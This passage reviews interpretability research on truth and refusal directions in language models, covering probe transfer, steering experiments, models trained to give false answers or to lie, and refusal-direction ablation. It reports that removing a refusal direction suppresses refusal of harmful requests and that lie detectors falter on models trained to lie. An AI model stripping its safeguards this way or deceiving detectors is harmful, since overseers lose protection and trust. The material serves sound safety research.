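Bao and colleagues sampled many answers to trivia questions and kept those that a probe classified as true, which raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. Their figures imply that the probe classified about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones as true. So the direction carries some information about whether trivia answers are correct, but a probe that is nearly perfect on simple statements can still be unreliable on text that a model writes.

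Marks and Tegmark's own transfer results also improved with model size. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, every kind of probe trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another was more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. The two sets of statements share no subject matter, so the probes were probably tracking something close to truth. Difference of means transferred worse than the other methods in the 7-billion-parameter model and about as well in the larger ones.

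Probes trained on likely text, by contrast, did well on the plain translations but worse than chance on datasets where probable text tends to be false. The truth probes therefore track more than whether text is probable. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the probes could still track whether people commonly believe a statement, because all the statements they used are uncontroversial.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

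To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark gave it a prompt with two labelled translations and a third that it had to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it from those at the end of a true one. Patching had already shown that activations there affect the answer. Except for those from the likely text, the directions came from statements about cities or numbers, so the probes had not been trained on translations.

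They measured the result with the normalized indirect effect. Let *D* be the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE", with *D*ₜ for true statements, *D*𝒻 for false ones, and *D*𝒻* for false ones after the intervention. The effect of turning false into true is

NIE = (*D*𝒻* − *D*𝒻) / (*D*ₜ − *D*𝒻).

An effect of 0 means the intervention changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. For example, if *D* is 0.7 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, and the intervention raises *D* for the false statements to 0.52, the effect is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. The effect of turning true into false is calculated with the same formula, with true and false statements swapped.

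In the table, each cell gives the effect for difference of means first and for logistic regression second.

| Training text | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.99 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 / 0.33 | 0.97 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
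| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 0.54 | 1.03 / 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.05 | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Difference of means has the larger effect in 17 of the 20 comparisons, even though the two methods classify translations about equally well. Its advantage is large in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, its advantage is modest for turning false into true, and both methods have effects close to 1 for turning true into false whenever the training text consists of true and false statements. Contrast-consistent search also does worse than difference of means in the smaller model, with effects of 0.31 and 0.73 after training on cities and their negations.

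The geometric argument against logistic regression predicts this advantage, but differences in vector length may account for part of it. Under Marks and Tegmark's scaling, the difference-of-means vector has the same length as *v*, while a vector at an angle *φ* to *v* has length ‖*v*‖ cos *φ*. At 60 degrees, the logistic regression vector would be half as long as *v*, and its component along *v* would be a quarter as long as *v*. This scaling is reasonable because it matches how far true and false statements differ along each direction. But the table compares vectors that may have very different lengths, so it doesn't show how the directions would compare at equal length.

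The vector's length may also explain a result that surprised Marks and Tegmark. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding "smaller than" statements to the training data reduced the effect of the difference-of-means vector from 0.71 to 0.26, although it made the probe more accurate on the same translations. In this model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. Pooling the two kinds cancels much of the difference, which could leave a vector that points more accurately toward truth but is too short to change the answer. The probe's accuracy would not suffer, because its classifications don't depend on the vector's length.

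### The strength of the direction from likely text

The direction from merely likely text did not accurately separate true from false statements in general, yet in the 13-billion-parameter model it achieved 70% of the full change from "FALSE" to "TRUE". This is the most troubling result in the table, because if an effect of 0.77 showed that the cities direction represents truth, an effect of 0.70 would seem to show nearly the same for a direction that represents probability.

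Marks and Tegmark did not settle this but suggested that the choice of test statements may be responsible. Among plain translations, the true ones are almost always the probable ones. If the model partly relies on how well the two words go together, making a false translation look more probable would also make it look more true. The vector's length could also contribute. The most probable token and the 100th most probable are often very different words, so the average difference between their activations could be large. A vector twice as long as the truth vector would add the same amount along the truth direction even at a 60-degree angle to it.

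Intervening on negated translations could test the explanation, because improbable statements there are usually true. A direction for truth should still push the answer toward "TRUE", while one for probability might push it toward "FALSE". Marks and Tegmark measured the directions' effects only on plain translations, so the table is good evidence that these directions affect the answer, but weaker evidence that they do so by representing truth.

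Marks and Tegmark's results are consistent with the experiments on sentiment, in which a direction trained by intervention had a larger effect than difference of means, because Marks and Tegmark did not test a direction of that kind. Difference of means can be the most effective of the methods that never use the output and still be less effective than one that optimizes for it. On sentiment, logistic regression did about as well as difference of means, perhaps because the film-review template made the two methods' directions almost identical.

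### Models trained to make mistakes

None of these tests separates truth from the answer the model is about to give, since a capable model usually labels simple statements correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give false answers in certain contexts. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, giving 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In addition problems, the mistake is to accept a sum if its first digit is one too high. In film and product reviews, it is to call a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

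Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's examples and tested them on Bob's. A probe that reads the model's output should reproduce Bob's mistakes, while a probe that reads the correct answer should not. They report the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is how well a probe that has learned Bob's answers predicts the truth, and the ceiling is how well a probe can predict the truth from Alice's examples. In the hardest test, where the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87.

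| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy examples to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means, contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% |

For the contrast pairs, Mallen and colleagues ran each prompt with both possible answers attached and gave the probe both activations. In both columns, the probes' predictions mostly matched the correct answer rather than the model's output. Difference of means transferred well but had no clear advantage over logistic regression.

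Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed Bob's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer in which a probe came close to its best performance on familiar data, so they did not need any of Bob's examples to make the choice.

Mallen and colleagues also intervened by reflecting each activation across the average along the probe's direction. Difference-of-means directions changed the output much more than those from logistic regression or discriminant analysis. This supports Marks and Tegmark's comparison but has the same ambiguity about length, because a reflection also moves each class's average activation by ‖*v*‖ cos *φ*. The effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes tracked truth best. They suggest that later layers may respond erratically to altered activations.

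Quirky models are a rather easy test for a truth probe. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, and the fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, so the model probably still computes the correct answer much as it did before. When Mallen and colleagues allowed fine-tuning to change all the weights, the share recovered by difference of means fell from 68% to 57%. Also, truth and "what a reliable person would answer" give the same labels on Alice's examples, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either.

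*Did you lie?* argues that most models trained to lie are poor tests of lie detectors, because there is too little evidence that they believe something different from what they say. It introduces 13 reasoning models whose written reasoning contains such evidence. Detectors performed better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. But when the model had been trained to lie, every detector that used activations or output probabilities became much less accurate. The success with Bob may therefore not extend to a model that has learned to be more thoroughly dishonest.

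### Facts that change sides during a conversation

Bob's mistakes come from training, but an ordinary conversation can also change what a model asserts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. They wrote yes-or-no questions, balanced so that "yes" and "no" were equally often correct, and recorded the activation as the model read each possible answer. They then trained a logistic regression probe to recognize the correct answers. For a set of questions, they define

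margin = Σ [*s*(correct answer) − *s*(wrong answer)],

where *s* is the probe's score. A positive margin means that the probe favors the correct answers overall, and a negative margin means that it favors the wrong ones.

In a warm-up experiment, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and included two examples of wrong answers in the prompt. The probe's margin on basic science questions became negative. This probe may have tracked which answer was appropriate, so they trained another on both normal and opposite-day prompts, where it had to identify correct answers whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

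They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it endorses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin on general science questions stayed positive, but on questions about the topic of each conversation it became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | After the conversation |
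|---|---|---|
| General facts (either conversation) | 99% correct | 95% correct |
| Consciousness | 86% correct | 36% correct |
| Chakras | 78% correct | 0% correct |

Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but Lampinen and colleagues got a similar reversal when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a scripted argument between two chatbots, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at a user's request had much less effect. When a user asked the model to review its statements about chakras and it criticized them, the margin partly recovered.

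A simple explanation for all of these observations is that the direction encodes what is correct according to the character the model is playing. On opposite day, the character knows the facts and says the reverse. In the chakra conversation, the character holds the false beliefs but still knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum. The model need not share the character's beliefs, just as the author of a story need not share those of its characters. Lampinen and colleagues also favor a role-play explanation and say that the reversal need not reflect a change in what the model knows.

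This evidence against a stable truth direction is open to several objections. The experiment covers only a few conversations, and some questions about a model's consciousness have no agreed answer, although the chakra questions are clearer. Lampinen and colleagues used logistic regression, and a difference-of-means direction might behave differently. They also trained only on general questions, and a probe trained on conversations of this kind might find a direction that stays fixed. But the reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as the layers contained readable information about facts, and it persisted in later layers. It was therefore not limited to the late layers, where Mallen and colleagues' probes sometimes followed the output.

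Model size may partly explain why the two studies differ. Lampinen and colleagues saw weaker reversals in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and little change in the 4-billion-parameter version, and all the quirky models had 12 billion parameters or fewer. However, Mallen and colleagues' probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models. The kind of falsehood probably matters too, since Bob's simple rules are unlikely to make the model represent the world differently.

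The effect of steering also varied with context, so an intervention that works in one context may have a different effect in another. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction, at the token before the answer, that made the model say "yes" more often in an empty context. Adding it after the chakra conversation made the model say "no" more often to questions about chakras, while adding it after the consciousness conversation still made "yes" more likely. This direction is not the one that reversed in the other experiments, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the reversing direction to answer.

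### Correctness and the model's own preferences

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that directions for correctness actually track the probability the model gives to each answer. They group all the texts that lead to the same answer into an "answer basin" and call their total probability the basin's mass. In a free-form math problem, for example, many solutions can end in 12, and the mass of 12 is the sum of their probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they calculate the mass from the probabilities of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options.

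Correct answers usually have more mass than wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness could learn either property. To separate them, Yu and colleagues chose two sets of training questions, one with pairs in which the correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one and one with pairs in which it had much less. In both sets, the probe learned to give the correct answer the higher score. They tested the probes on the same new questions about science, social bias and safety, in four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

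The baseline was to choose the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. Probes from the first set beat this baseline in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and probes from the second set did worse than it in all 12. If the probes had learned only correctness, the choice of training pairs should not have mattered so much.

Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers to predict which one the model preferred. On new school science questions, the answer these probes ranked highest was correct 70–83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50–65% for the baseline. Probes trained on pairs with large differences in mass, not restricted to wrong answers, reached 73–87%. The baseline, the average log-probability of the answer's words, is somewhat weak because the probes learn to imitate the model's choices among lettered options, which may be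 more accurate. Even so, a probe clearly doesn't need examples of correct answers to become good at finding them.

The steering experiment used a version of difference of means. Yu and colleagues averaged the activation for the correct answer minus the activation for the wrong one, and added the resulting vector to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The vector was built to favor correct answers, but it raised the log-probability of whichever answer already had more mass more than that of the other answer, even when the answer with more mass was wrong.

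Let *c* be the contribution of correctness to the difference between two answers, and let *m* be the contribution of the model's preference. Training pairs in which the model prefers the correct answer give *c* + *m*, and pairs in which it prefers the wrong one give *c* − *m*. Yu and colleagues plotted the two average vectors using principal components fitted to both sets of differences together, and the vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. This would suggest that *c* is small, but such a plot emphasizes *m*, which varies between the sets, and can leave out *c*, which they share. A better test would average the two vectors, which cancels *m*, and check whether the result still identifies correct answers.

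A more basic objection is that when a model gives a wrong answer more probability than the correct one, it has often made a mistake. A direction that represents what the model takes to be true should then favor the wrong answer, which would satisfy Harding's requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. The reversals are therefore evidence against a direction for actual correctness, but not against one for the model's belief. Yu and colleagues also found that correct and wrong answers become harder to separate as their probability masses approach each other. This is also compatible with a direction for belief, because a model that gives two answers the same probability may not know which is right. A direction computed from two classes has no separate category for not knowing, which is a reason to prefer the multiclass approach that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) propose in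 *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*.

A model's beliefs and its answer probabilities differ only when it outputs an answer that it internally represents as false. Bob's examples are designed to be such cases, and on them the middle-layer probes mostly followed the truth even though the model's output did not. This is hard to explain if the directions track only the probability of the model's answer in the current context.

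Marks and Tegmark's interventions are also hard to explain as only strengthening existing preferences. A vector that did this would make the model more confident that a false translation is false, but theirs made it answer "TRUE". However, they changed the activations over the statement, while Yu and colleagues changed those at the answer, and the directions at the two places may represent different things. The control with likely text doesn't settle the matter either. It separates truth from a statement's probability as text, but a model can assign a negated statement a low probability and still give "TRUE" a high probability when asked to label it.

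## Interventions on refusal and the number of directions behind it

Refusal is a convenient behavior for intervention experiments because it is visible in a model's output, whereas whether a model represents a statement as true cannot be observed directly. It is also the subject of the best-known claim that one difference-of-means direction controls what a model does. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones. They took these activations at the fixed chat template tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply.

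Adding the resulting vector made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the ground that this "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing its direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

The vector may have produced the yoga reply by making the model treat yoga as harmful, or by making it start refusing and then give a reason to match. Contrasting harmful with harmless instructions can't show which happened, because harmfulness and refusal are almost completely confounded: chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions and answer nearly all harmless ones.

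### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

In these experiments, a direction is "sufficient" for refusal if adding it to the activations makes the model refuse when it otherwise would not, and "necessary" if removing the activations' component along it mostly stops refusal. Both terms describe the effects of interventions, and many directions can meet both definitions.

Suppose a model has three features at right angles to one another, and refuses whenever their sum is above 2. Harmful requests set all three features to 1, and harmless ones set them to 0. Adding 3 to any one feature makes the model refuse a harmless request, so each feature is sufficient. Removing any one feature from a harmful request lowers the sum to 2, and the model complies, so each feature is also necessary. The difference of means, (1, 1, 1), passes both tests, and so does every direction that combines the three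 features with positive or zero weights.

A researcher who tested only (1, 1, 1) would correctly report that a single direction is necessary and sufficient, but it would be a mistake to infer that the model has only one refusal feature. Finding three successful directions would not mean that the model has three ways of deciding either, since this model decides with a single weighted sum.

### Harmfulness and refusal

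In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by using a model's mistakes, the harmful instructions it accepts and the harmless ones it refuses. They examined activations in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. Activations for the mistakes grouped with those for other instructions of the same harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but with those for instructions that received the same response at the end of the prompt.

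The difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1. The low similarity may come partly from comparing two token positions, since a model can store the same information along different directions at different positions.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request causes refusal, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test on which the two would have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wants to make a cake, asked whether the request could cause harm, and specified the answers "Certainly" and "No". The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model normally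 answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". Here "No" means that the request is harmless, so the refusal direction seems to favor words that usually express refusal, whatever they mean in context.

A reader of the online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is not refusing, and that a real refusal would decline to answer the question. The researchers agreed that the direction may work more shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. They expected a mixture of responses if the prompt did not specify the two answers.

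The test is more convincing for the harmfulness direction than for the refusal direction. A vector that only caused refusal would not make the model say "Certainly". But the refusal direction might also make a cake seem somewhat more harmful, and this could be hidden because the direction pushes the model toward "No".

Other evidence suggests that a model can detect harm without refusing. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness clusters in Qwen2. It was 75% accurate on harmful prompts that used persuasion to avoid refusal, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers.

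Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, used a cleaner contrast, computing the refusal direction from harmful requests alone. They subtracted the mean activation for requests the model carried out from the mean for those it refused. They then compared ordinary conversation with settings where the model could use software tools. Refusal rates were 16 to 84 percentage points lower with tools in all eight models, although harmfulness remained easy to read from the activations. At the same harmfulness reading, the models were less likely to refuse when they had tools, so the decision to refuse must depend on something besides the harm signal.

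### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions that pass Arditi and colleagues' two tests. They used gradient descent to train directions on the model's output, as distributed alignment search does, and penalized changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. They then trained sets of perpendicular vectors *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ so that every combination

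*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, with every *λ* ≥ 0 and at least one above 0,

would also pass. These combinations form a cone. Negative weights are not allowed, because a vector pointing the opposite way would work against refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones, but as the number of dimensions increased, more of the directions sampled from a cone had weak effects.

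The three-feature model above also has a cone of refusal directions, although its final decision is a single weighted sum, so a cone is weak evidence for several separate decision mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference of means, and it works in real models. It would have no effect in the three-feature model, where the decision uses the difference of means as its direction, so the result rules out this simplest arrangement. The result is still compatible with a single weighted sum whose weights are at an angle to the difference of means, which Belrose's theorem on steering allows.

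The perpendicular directions were also not independent. Removing one reduced the other's strength in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions satisfy it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition, each less effective than the last, and removing more of them at once had a larger effect.

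Wollschläger and colleagues take this as confirmation that distinct mechanisms drive refusal. It is good evidence for distinct signals, but signals can be independent in this sense and have cumulative effects while contributing to the same sum, as the three features in the example do. The researchers also acknowledge that training all the directions toward the same target responses may have limited their ability to find fully separate mechanisms.

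### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned safety, such as refusals of hate speech and help with crime. Others concerned incomplete questions, tasks the model cannot do, requests that treat it as human, and harmless requests that it wrongly refuses.

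In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

Unrelated directions usually have a cosine near zero, but two directions that use the same harmless prompts for comparison, as ten of the 11 do, can have a cosine of 0.5 without sharing a refusal component. If the mean activations for hate speech, incomplete questions and the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless mean to the other two are then 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5. This would happen even if hate speech and incomplete questions had nothing in common, so the case for a common component needs other evidence.

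Joad and colleagues' main evidence is that steering along the different directions had similar effects. They used 200 prompts, half of which the unsteered model refused. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92%, both for requests the model should refuse and for those it should answer. Differences between directions would be hard to see at rates so close to 100%, but weaker steering also gave a broadly similar trade-off between the two rates across directions.

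The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen-7B, which left the refusal rates at about 50% and 47%. This direction tends to produce short expressions of confusion, and the classifier that scored the replies may not have counted all of them as refusals.

The directions did change how the models refused. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is not human, while directions from safety datasets produced warnings about harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the source of this pattern and found a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, along with a longer list of features specific to a few kinds, such as legal disclaimers. This suggests that a large push along almost any of the directions raises the shared features enough to cause refusal, while the specific features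 affect the wording.

When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the incomplete, impossible, unanswerable and humanizing requests, so the sharing between kinds of refusal is only partial. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal more broadly. The researchers see this as a sign of a substantial common component, but an average of 11 directions contains part of each, so it could suppress refusal broadly even without such a component.

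### How many dimensions control refusal

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measure the number of directions by calling a behavior *t*-dimensionally steerable if adding and removing directions both become more effective as the number of directions rises to *t*, and hardly improve after that. They tested one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, computing the directions from 200 pairs of texts each time.

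For safety refusals, one dimension was enough in both models. In Qwen, K-means, PCA, and singular value decomposition (SVD, which is like PCA but without subtracting the mean first) each gave an effective direction. In Llama, only K-means and SVD did. Wang and colleagues conclude that distinct directions can give comparable control, as Wollschläger and colleagues had found.

The agreement between K-means and SVD is weak support for this. With one cluster, K-means applied to the differences within pairs gives their mean, which is the difference-of-means vector. SVD often gives nearly the same direction when the differences mostly point the same way. PCA subtracts this mean before computing directions of variation, which may explain why it failed in Llama. PCA's success in Qwen is more interesting because it suggests that a direction along which the differences vary can also control refusal.

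Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to safety, in which a system prompt tells the model to refuse every request, even a question about nuclear fission. Removing the safety directions had little effect on these refusals, so the researchers computed new directions from pairs in which the same harmless question was followed by either a refusal or a helpful reply. Even five dimensions did not give reliable control. Removing them was ineffective in Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent.

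They infer that general refusal has a richer geometry. A simpler explanation is that they found the wrong directions. The activations came from the end of a finished reply, so the directions may encode that the text contains a refusal, but whatever makes the model refuse must act before it writes anything. The instruction to refuse also stays in the prompt, where later tokens can attend to it. The experiment does show that the direction for safety refusals does not control refusal in general.

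### The same model before safety training

Researchers compare a chat model's activations with those of its base model to see what the training added. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, found that the difference also includes the effect of formatting, because researchers normally give the chat model its template and the base model raw text.

Nakamura first gave both models the same template. This reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the squared size of the activation differences by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, to between 12 and 17. But the main direction of the change was still only weakly aligned with Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. Nakamura then also subtracted the average change on harmless requests, which economists call a difference-in-differences design. For each method, the table gives the average cosine across layers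 between the refusal direction and the main direction of the change.

| Model | Usual comparison | Same template | Same template, harmless change subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Some agreement in the last column is built in. Let *C* be the mean activation in the chat model and *B* the mean in the base model, on harmful (*h*) or harmless (*n*) requests. The average change after the subtraction is

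(*C*ₕ − *B*ₕ) − (*C*ₙ − *B*ₙ) = (*C*ₕ − *C*ₙ) − (*B*ₕ − *B*ₙ).

The average change is the chat model's difference of means minus the base model's. If the base model did not separate harmful from harmless requests at all, the average change would match the refusal direction exactly. Lower cosines may indicate how much of the contrast existed before safety training. For example, suppose the base model's difference is (3, 0), for harmfulness, and training adds (0, 4), for refusal. The chat model's difference of means is then (3, 4), and its cosine with what training added is 0.8. Cosines such as 0.77 and 0.86 would be consistent with a refusal direction that mixes an older harm signal with a newer refusal signal. This interpretation is only approximate because Nakamura used the largest singular direction of the changes instead of their average, and the cosine of 0.50 in Qwen leaves much unexplained.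 The cosine in Qwen also varied by layer, with a maximum of 0.80.

In Olmo 3, an open model with released training checkpoints, most of the refusal direction appears to emerge in post-training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a cosine of 0.155 between the chat model's refusal direction and the base model's direction for the same contrast. Directions for moral content had already formed during the original training, and their cosine with the base model's versions was still about 0.76 after post-training.

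### Several mechanisms or a shared final step

A model could have many refusal features that feed into a shared final step. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tried to distinguish this from fully separate circuits. In Gemma-2-9B, they compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as requests to see its system prompt. The directions for the two kinds of refusal, each measured relative to neutral questions, were about 75 degrees apart. When they compared the two kinds directly, the neutral questions fell between them.

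Khindkar and Povarova then suppressed the sparse autoencoder features associated with each kind of refusal at three depths. In the middle of the model, suppressing either set mainly affected the matching kind of refusal. Three-quarters of the way through, suppressing the harm features weakened both kinds. They think the results favor separate circuits, because the two sets of features mattered at different depths. But we would expect the overlap late in the model if separate detectors fed a shared step. With only 10 to 20 test prompts of each kind, the experiment is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

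Their steering result is clearer, although it comes from only ten prompts. Adding the harmful-minus-neutral vector to questions about the model left most of the refusals in place but changed their wording. Safety-related expressions such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random vectors of the same size. The difference-of-means vector therefore carries information about the reasons for refusing as well as the decision to refuse. It can also carry information about topic. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied "I don't know" refusals in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and found that the difference of means picked up the topics of the questions, while a trained probe mostly detected the opening words of a refusal.

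The evidence for a shared step is strongest near the start of the reply. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, and *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* also found that different kinds of harm keep separate directions within a common space. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the token where four models commit to a reply vary along about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at tokens within the request. In Olmo 3, patching more of the moral content from one request into another kept increasing the effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after a single harm direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on broader moral content, so the inputs to the refusal decision differ between models.

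In safety refusals, several harm signals most likely converge on a narrow final step. Arditi and colleagues' direction controls that step, but it also includes some of the harm signals and some of the wording that goes with them. Other refusals probably share only part of this mechanism, because many of them persist when the safety direction is removed.

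## Benchmarks of detection and steering

The experiments on sentiment, truth and refusal each studied a concept that researchers had good reason to expect in a language model. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods on 500 concepts and scored detection separately from steering. The difference of means was among the best methods at detecting concepts, but it was far worse at steering than a simple prompt.

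### How AxBench tests a concept

Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a list of labels for sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive examples by answering instructions with responses that included the concept. The 72 negative examples are Gemma's ordinary answers to instructions. The detection test also includes harder negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in another sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, that could be a text about the card game bridge.

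Each label describes a direction that a sparse autoencoder had already found, so the benchmark can't measure what share of all concepts have directions. Wu and colleagues add that the labels often describe particular words rather than more abstract ideas.

The texts also contain two likely confounds. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma the negative ones, so a difference of means may partly capture their different writing styles. The positive instructions all come from one genre (text, code or math), while the negative ones come from all three, so the vector for a programming concept may partly represent code in general. The harder negatives lower the score of a method that detects only GPT-4o-mini's style, but they can't correct the vector because they appear only in the test.

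Wu and colleagues used layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter version. The table gives averages over all four. LoReFT and LoRA are fine-tuning methods that train relatively few parameters. ReFT-r1, introduced in the same paper, trains one vector to both detect and steer.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
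| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

### Detection

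The top three methods do not differ significantly, and a classifier that only counts words, without using Gemma's activations, performs nearly as well. An AUROC above 0.9 on this benchmark therefore mostly shows that the concept is easy to recognize from the text, and is weak evidence about how the model represents it.

A harder version of the test adds 3,600 negative texts, so that only about 1% of the texts contain the concept. Wu and colleagues report the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the texts with the concept and raises few false alarms. The difference of means drops from 0.90–0.93 on balanced data to 0.71–0.79, depending on the layer, while word counts drop further, to 0.52–0.56. The activations therefore contain useful information that word counts miss. Part of the gap probably comes from Gemma's earlier training, in which it learned which words and phrases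 go together, whereas a word counter can use only the vocabulary in 144 examples.

### Steering

For the steering test, the models answered ten instructions per concept at each of 14 steering strengths. Another language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so any 0 makes it 0. A response with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.5. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

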